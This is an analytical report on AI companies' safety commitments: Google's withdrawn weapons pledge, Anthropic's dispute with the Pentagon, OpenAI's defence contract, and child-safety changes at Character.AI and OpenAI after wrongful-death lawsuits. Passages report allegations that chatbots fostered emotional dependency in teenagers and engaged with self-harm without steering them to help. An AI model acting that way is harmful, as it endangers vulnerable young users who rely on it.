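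OpenAI's next revision of its Preparedness Framework will provide better evidence. The company said in August that it was rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were by then approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risks of a training run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices, and it does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December. The promise to halt development at the Critical level was easy to make when no model was close to it. OpenAI now has models close to that level, so keeping the promise in the new version would expose it to repeated delays.

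## Limits on military use at Google and Anthropic

Safety frameworks mostly cover what developers build and release. Google and Anthropic also set limits on what armed forces could do with their AI. After its staff protested, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew the promise in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and kept refusing after the government labelled the company a security risk. No law required either company to set these limits, and the government used the law to oppose Anthropic's.

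### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017, Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Many employees learned about it from press reports in March 2018. Google said the software only flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses, but about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be "in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On June 1, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

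A week later, Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

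This wording left a lot to Google's judgement. Software that finds trucks in drone footage is not a weapon, and Google could say that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts time, even if an officer later used the results to choose a target. Governments also disagree about which norms on surveillance are internationally accepted. An outsider would have struggled to prove that Google had broken the pledge, so enforcing it fell mainly to the employees who knew what the company was working on.

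Those employees had considerable leverage in 2018. AI researchers were scarce, the protest was embarrassing, and Maven was a small contract. According to leaked internal emails, it was initially worth about $15 million, and Google hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $137 billion. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Google might well have lost the competition anyway, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that it sacrificed much.

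### What changed in seven years

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. In its new principles, it instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. They added that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people.

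Google's staff had lost much of their leverage by then. The company cut 12,000 jobs in 2023. In April 2024, it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. About 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter that year asking the company to end its military contracts, but it did not. Resigning in protest had also become less persuasive, because rival employers were taking military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and in November Meta and Anthropic made their models available to US defence agencies.

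New leadership is a weaker explanation, because Pichai ran Google throughout. But Google's founders gave up their executive jobs in 2019, and Thomas Kurian, who pursued government customers, took over the cloud business that same year. Hassabis also seems to have changed his position. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he and DeepMind's other founders reportedly obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology.

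The market had also grown. In 2022, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Language models also made the old distinction harder to apply, since the same general-purpose assistant can help an officer with both payroll and strike planning.

Staff's loss of leverage probably made the pledge easier to remove, but it does not explain the timing, because that leverage had been fading for years. Politics may explain the timing better, since Google acted two weeks after Donald Trump took office and four weeks after Meta loosened its moderation rules. However, there is no public evidence that officials asked Google to change its principles. Google also dropped the pledge without a public dispute over a particular contract, so nobody outside the company knows what Google would have lost by keeping the pledge.

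Google's defence work then expanded. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. That December, it launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. By June 2026, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for classified systems. A $200 million contract is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue, so Google probably cared more about its standing with a large cloud customer than about the contract.

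### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic never promised to stay out of military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that the company was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The armed forces used Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates for the programme Google had left.

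By early 2026, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, traces the dispute to January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

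Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each exception. He objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. US agencies can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance he objected to.

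His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He accepted that such weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, might one day be critical to national defence, but said current AI was too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the AI more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and force it to drop the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. He pointed out that the supply chain label treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act treated Claude as essential to it. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," he wrote.

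### Two laws and two courts

On February 27, President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and Hegseth announced the designation on X. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) lists five claims in the California suit, including that the government had punished Anthropic for its views and had not followed the procedure Congress required. Anthropic filed the second case directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives that court exclusive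 jurisdiction.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early decision | March 26: injunction in Anthropic's favour | April 8: court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main decision | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | The government was retaliating against a critic | Anthropic's control over Claude is a risk, whatever its motives |
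| Position in early December 2026 | Designation set aside, with an appeal expected | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing apparently undecided |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, which made little sense if officials really feared sabotage.

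That ruling did not get Claude back into the Pentagon. Two weeks later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because the other designation remained in force. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael called the D.C. Circuit case the more important one and said about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other models.

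The D.C. Circuit then ruled for the government. Under FASCSA, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. Anthropic argued that this language was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read "manipulate" in its neutral sense of skilful control, and held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

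Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the words around "manipulate" describe malicious and deceptive acts, she concluded that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

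By then the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. This took longer than planned because so many systems depended on Claude, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean news report citing the BBC.

### Who should decide what the military may do

The government has a serious argument that the elected president and Congress, rather than Anthropic's unelected managers, should set the limits on military force. If every supplier could prohibit lawful uses it disliked, the armed forces would have to fight under dozens of companies' rules. Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

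The Pentagon disputed that. In a memorandum that the D.C. Circuit relied on, Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael wrote that it raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software.

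That worry is more reasonable for AI than for most equipment. A manufacturer that disapproves of a war usually cannot change a missile it has already delivered. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude, but the court's majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not use AI that was "trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as finding that the department "reasonably feared" such interference.

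These arguments justify buying from another company, which Amodei accepted the Pentagon had the right to do. They are less convincing as a reason for the designation, which also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The Pentagon could have protected itself by ending the contract and requiring other suppliers to have a backup. Michael himself said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

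The government's case also depends on existing law setting the right limits. That is doubtful for purchased data, since members of both parties in Congress have objected to the government buying it. Congress could settle the matter by banning such purchases or clearly authorising them. Until it does, allowing "any lawful use" leaves the decision largely to officials.

The ruling also matters to other companies. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive tool for government buyers. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic could also have to choose between accepting the government's demands and risking the label. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that 17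 former officials from both parties told the court that its decision would "threaten all defense contractors".

As with Meta's moderation rules, legal exposure here weighed against keeping the commitment. Anthropic incurred a legal penalty by keeping its limits and avoided no damages. Its leaders therefore had to care enough about the limits to accept both the penalty and the lost business, whereas Meta yielded to a vaguer threat.

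### What the refusal cost and gained

The contract itself was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) gives its value as $200 million. That was a ceiling spread over two years, so Anthropic stood to lose at most about $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue it reported in February 2026.

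The threatened cost was far larger. Hegseth's first announcement demanded that every military contractor stop working with Anthropic. Those contractors include Amazon and Google, which supply much of the computing power Anthropic needs. The company's finance chief told the California court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, partly because cautious customers might leave.

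The formal letter was much narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on March 5, states that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. Amodei also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and described the harm to Anthropic as fairly contained.

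Anthropic does not seem to have published a total for the revenue it lost over its limits on military use. As a rough guess, the contract, cancelled work for other agencies and lost sales to defence contractors might together come to a few hundred million dollars a year. Amodei says that Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The limits on military use clearly did not cripple the company, which had sold shares to the public by the end of November.

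The refusal also brought Anthropic some benefits. The following weekend, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. This goodwill probably helped with recruitment and consumer sales, but nobody has measured by how much, and Anthropic was growing quickly for other reasons. Its leaders also could not have counted on this goodwill when they refused.

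The military seems to have managed without Claude. Michael said that users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both had reasons to play down the disruption, but if they are even roughly right, the Pentagon lost little from Anthropic's refusal.

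### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified systems on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It lists three "red lines" that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract also lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", a principle Anthropic had rejected. The published clauses are also narrower than the red lines.

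| OpenAI's red line | Published contract language | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Cases where none of these requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | The system "shall not be intentionally used" to monitor Americans, including with purchased personal data | Monitoring that the Pentagon considers incidental |
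| High-stakes decisions | The system will not make decisions that require human approval under the same rules | Decisions for which the rules require no approval |

The wording on purchased data directly addresses Amodei's main example. The agreement as first announced did not include it. OpenAI added it on March 2, after three days of criticism, along with an assurance that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, and Altman conceded that the original deal had looked rushed.

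Soon after the announcement, Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claim about surveillance was "misleading at best". The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof that its limits would hold. The public has seen only extracts from the contract, and the work is classified.

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. It runs the models through its own cloud arrangement, keeps its safety filters in place, and has engineers with security clearance working alongside the military. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. This restriction rules out putting the model inside a drone that has lost its connection, but it's less clear whether it stops a model in a data centre from choosing targets for a connected drone.

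OpenAI also says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not weaken the limits. The published extract gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause on human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy". A court might not read that wording as fixing the rules permanently.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but that would be risky after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The majority treated Anthropic's ability to change how Claude behaves as a supply chain risk in itself, and OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety filters gives it a similar ability. The same reasoning might apply to OpenAI if it used that discretion to block something the Pentagon wanted.

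OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in March over how quickly the company had approved the agreement. Pressure from staff and complaints from users may have contributed to the added wording. Staff pressure had stopped Google's work on Maven, but it did not stop OpenAI's agreement. Google's employees had asked their company eight years earlier to give up one small contract, whereas OpenAI's staff would have had to persuade theirs to turn down a major customer just as a rival was losing it.

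### Why Anthropic held this line

Hegseth made his demand on the same day that Anthropic published the policy dropping its pledge to pause training. Within a week, the same leaders gave up one commitment and defended another, though their general concern about AI had not changed. The differences between the two commitments are therefore more useful for explaining these decisions than any general description of the company's character.

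The military limits covered only two uses by one kind of customer, and Amodei said they had not been a barrier to the military's adoption of Claude. Anthropic could keep them by declining to sign something, whereas a pause would have meant stopping its main activity for an unknown length of time. The expected harm to the company was also limited, at least if the courts made the government follow the law. Anthropic could not be sure of that when it refused, as Hegseth's first announcement showed a day later, so its leaders were prepared to risk more than the company eventually lost.

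Anthropic also could not have presented a concession as a technical revision, because the Pentagon's demand and deadline were public. The military's use of Claude on classified networks is much harder to observe, even for Anthropic, which seems to have learned about the Maduro operation only indirectly. Outsiders could tell whether the company had kept the limits in its contract, but not whether the military had always respected them.

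The last difference concerns rivals. Anthropic abandoned the pause partly because it thought pausing alone would do little good while others continued. It could have reasoned the same way about the military limits, since OpenAI stepped in within a day. It didn't, which suggests that its leaders were concerned not only with what would happen in the world but also with what they would take part in, which they could decide whatever their competitors did.

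Google's experience suggests that being able to keep a limit regardless of rivals is not enough by itself. Google could easily have afforded to stay out of weapons work whatever its rivals did, but its leaders stopped wanting to. Its pledge was vaguer than Anthropic's, and the employees who had forced it on the company were no longer able to defend it. Google could also remove the pledge in a general update to its principles, without publicly yielding to anyone.

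Anthropic most likely refused the Pentagon's terms out of conviction, since nobody could have penalised it for accepting them and the government did penalise it for refusing. However, its limit on autonomous weapons may not last as well as its limit on mass surveillance. Anthropic objects to mass surveillance on principle and because of a gap in the law, but it objects to autonomous weapons mostly because they are unreliable, a problem it has offered to help fix. If models become reliable enough, the company could drop the weapons limit without contradicting anything Amodei wrote in February, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had changed its mind because of the evidence or the pressure.

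## Chatbot protections for minors after wrongful-death lawsuits

Anthropic had to resist the government to keep its limits on military use, whereas chatbot makers faced legal pressure to protect young users better. Parents who had lost teenage sons sued Character.AI in October 2024 and OpenAI in August 2025, and both companies then added protections for minors. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy less than a year after its strictest measure took effect, so its case also shows what can happen to a protection when the company runs out of money.

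### Character.AI and the Garcia suit

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or characters users invent. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded it in 2021. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google rehired both men in August 2024 and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

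Two months later, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of the chatbots. Other families later sued, alleging that chatbots had exposed their children to sexual content or encouraged self-harm. The families' claims included negligence, product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

The company first added pop-up messages directing users to mental health services, then announced a more restricted model for teenagers in December 2024 and activity summaries for parents in March 2025. These changes still allowed teenagers to talk to chatbots for hours.

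On October 29, 2025, Character.AI went much further and said it would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. Those users could still make videos and stories with the characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company also promised a new system for checking users' ages.

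Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes Character.AI as calling these steps "more conservative than our peers" and "the right thing to do". But the company also cited questions from regulators, and it was facing several lawsuits and an FTC inquiry. It had a commercial motive too. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* describes its search for a buyer or new investors earlier in 2025, and either would presumably have paid more for a company less likely to attract new lawsuits. The company could have believed the steps were right and still taken them mainly for legal, regulatory or commercial reasons.

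The families' lawyers disagreed about how much the ban meant. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Matthew Bergman said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation. Meetali Jain called it a good first step but said it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", since adults can also become dependent on them.

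### Was the ban enforced, and what did it cost?

Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, about six weeks after the ban took effect. It was the first state to sue over harm to children from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General argued that the change "was not a complete ban" and that the company could not effectively verify ages. A statement in The Levisa Lazer, a local newspaper, mentioned critics who found it "comical" how easily children could get around the company's new safety features. These claims come from the plaintiff, which had an interest in making the ban look weak.

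eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives a more favourable account. It reports that Character.AI removed the chat function from its under-18 service and introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026. The company therefore seems to have enforced the ban on users it knew were minors, but in Australia the age checks arrived after the ban had started.

A year after the ban, about 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million US accounts still belonged to registered minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). Minors could keep their accounts for other features, so this figure doesn't show how many were still chatting. It also excludes teenagers who had given a false date of birth. No independent audit seems to have measured how many of them got past the checks.

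The ban may not have cost Character.AI much. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the chief executive supplied to the bankruptcy court, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. If minors accounted for a tenth of both, in line with their share of accounts, removing them would have cut monthly revenue by about $0.5 million and computing costs by about $1 million.

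This is only a rough estimate. Minors may have been a much larger share of the heaviest users, and the videos and stories they could still make also use computing power. Losing young users might also have put off investors who cared about growth. But the ban could plausibly have saved the company money, so keeping it for a year is weak evidence of the company's conviction.

### The Raine suit and OpenAI's response

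Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI promised parental controls the same day and released them about a month later. Parents who link their account to their child's can restrict some features, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress.

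In September 2025, OpenAI said it would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT and treat them as minors if it was unsure. In December, it added rules for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). It began estimating ages more widely in January 2026.

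OpenAI probably faced a larger financial threat that autumn than the lawsuit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. *Too much chatter*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes a letter in which they reminded OpenAI's board of that review and raised reports linking chatbots to suicides. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in a later case, half of a $40 billion investment by SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026.

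OpenAI therefore had about $20 billion at stake in a restructuring that the two officials could obstruct, far more than any likely award in one wrongful-death case. In late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to his concerns, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. The officials' review explains the speed of OpenAI's changes at least as well as the Raine suit does, although the suit was one reason the officials were concerned about child safety.

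### The allegation that OpenAI loosened its rules

The Raines amended their complaint on October 22, 2025, to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm so that people would use ChatGPT more. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, explains that this changed the case from one about reckless indifference to one about intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

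| Date of rule | What OpenAI told its models to do about self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse to discuss it |
| May 2024 | Stay in the conversation and let the user feel heard, but do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations; self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content, but the ban on encouraging or enabling it remained |

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* notes that OpenAI made the May 2024 change five days before launching GPT-4o, which the complaint says OpenAI designed to make users emotionally dependent. It argues that the new instructions contradicted each other because they required the model to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. It also says that after the February 2025 change, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

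The wording of the rules is strong evidence that OpenAI changed them, but much weaker evidence of why. A flat refusal can leave a distressed person feeling rejected, and crisis counsellors also try to keep people talking. OpenAI could therefore have made the May 2024 change to help users, even if it carried out the change badly. The rise in Adam's use fits the family's account, but he might have turned to ChatGPT more often because he was becoming more distressed. Internal messages about the decision would be better evidence, and a trial could make them public.

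OpenAI did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment, but it has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for Adam's death. In its formal answer in November 2025, it said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The second argument is rather weak, because OpenAI had no parental controls or age prediction while he was using ChatGPT, so it could do little to enforce that requirement.

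The amended complaint also shows how abandoning a safeguard can increase legal exposure, because the family can cite the 2022 rule as proof that OpenAI knew how to make its models refuse.

### Relaxing the limits for adults

On October 14, 2025, eight days before the Raines amended their complaint, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax many of ChatGPT's restrictions. He said the company had imposed them because of concerns about mental health, but that they had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI had since dealt with the most serious risks and would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations from December.

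OpenAI was making its protection of minors depend more heavily on its ability to tell a 16-year-old from an adult, though it was not breaking a promise to protect them. It missed the December date, postponed the feature to early 2026, and in March reportedly shelved it indefinitely. Legal risk may have contributed, since mistaking a minor for an adult would have given that minor sexual content while the company was already defending suits over children's safety.

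Unlike Character.AI, which excluded teenagers from its open-ended chats, OpenAI never excluded them from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says that nearly nine in ten of the company's teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week, and compares keeping them out to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet. This argument is reasonable for a general-purpose assistant. Teenagers are also future paying customers, so OpenAI would have given up more than Character.AI by banning them.

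Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, for deceptive practices and public nuisance. The complaint opens by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so," then lists advertisements that assure parents ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. OpenAI introduced the controls after an earlier lawsuit, and Florida is now using the company's description of them as evidence. Florida also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable, a threat that would remain just as strong if a company had too few assets to pay damages.

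On August 18, OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that starts automatically when it knows or suspects that a user is under 18. According to Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the mode adds content safeguards, expands parental controls and limits how far ChatGPT may pretend to be human. The last change addresses one of the Raines' main complaints, though only for users whom OpenAI identifies as teenagers. Torney and Radesky welcomed the approach but wanted evidence that it works. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that age prediction and parental monitoring both have limits. OpenAI announced further protections for teenagers on October 30, according to its *Safety* page.

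OpenAI has kept adding protections for more than a year after the first suit. But the legal threat also grew over that period, so nobody knows whether the company would keep the protections if the threat receded.

### What the timing shows

| Date | Lawsuits and official pressure | Safety changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adds pop-ups about mental health services |
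| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies; the Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | California and Delaware press OpenAI; the FTC questions seven companies | OpenAI announces age prediction and releases parental controls |
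| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243; the Raines amend their complaint; senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI announces its ban |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general write to 13 companies | OpenAI adds rules for under-18s to its Model Spec |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI settles five cases; Kentucky sues it | OpenAI applies age prediction more widely |
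| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI and Altman | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy | OpenAI announces more protections for teenagers |
| November–December 2026 | 42 attorneys general oppose the terms of Character.AI's sale | Character.AI excludes minors' accounts from the sale |

Both companies made their most important changes after families had sued them, and several changes came within weeks of a new suit. The suits very likely had some effect. But Character.AI waited a year after Garcia's suit to introduce the ban, and by then the industry was under other pressure too. From late August to late October 2025, it faced new demands from state attorneys general, an FTC inquiry, a California law, a federal bill and heavy press coverage.

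The California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

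Character.AI's ban on chats by minors went beyond SB 243, which doesn't prohibit them. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill the day he signed SB 243, which might suggest that the company acted out of conviction. However, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own ban, and a company that expects a ban may gain goodwill by adopting one first.

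The lawsuits also contributed to the other pressures on companies. Garcia campaigned for SB 243, and she and Matthew Raine testified to the US Senate in September 2025. The suits gave legislators, regulators and reporters specific cases to cite, so they affected companies partly through other people's reactions. A lawsuit can therefore change an industry even if the expected damages are small.

### Companies without a wrongful-death suit

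Companies that had not faced these suits provide a rough comparison. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers ran 1,050 automated conversations, many written as if by children aged 5 to 11. All five companies barred children under 13, although Google allowed them to use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts.

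When the supposed child gave an age or school year, the chatbots could correctly estimate the child's age 93–99% of the time when asked to. None blocked the child, and some insisted that the user was not a child while replying in childish language. OpenAI did no better than the other four companies, though it was the only one that families were suing over its own chatbot's alleged role in teenagers' deaths.

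The audit may be slightly unfair to OpenAI because the conversations averaged fewer than five exchanges and the company was still introducing age prediction, which relies on how someone uses an account over time. OpenAI also designed its new controls for teenagers, not younger children. X took a similarly narrow approach when it removed only the pictures named in copyright notices.

US privacy law may discourage companies from detecting which users are children. Its main duties apply to general-audience services only if the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13. A company that builds a system to detect these children can no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know about them.

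Other companies strengthened their protections without a wrongful-death suit. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to block their children from chatting with its AI characters. Reuters had recently published internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Australia's eSafety sent transparency notices to four companion chatbot companies that month. Some then improved their age checks, and one, Chub AI, withdrew from the country. Anthropic has required users of its public chatbot to be at least 18 since 2023, before any of these suits, although the rule costs Anthropic less because most of its revenue comes from businesses.

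Bad publicity or a regulator's questions can therefore produce similar changes. The comparison is imperfect because the attorneys general also threatened companies that families had not sued. The letter published by the Iowa Attorney General went to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It warned of possible civil and criminal liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

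### What other companies learn from a secret settlement

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The families had good reasons to settle, because it spared them years of litigation and a painful trial. But other companies learned much less from the settlements than they would have from verdicts.

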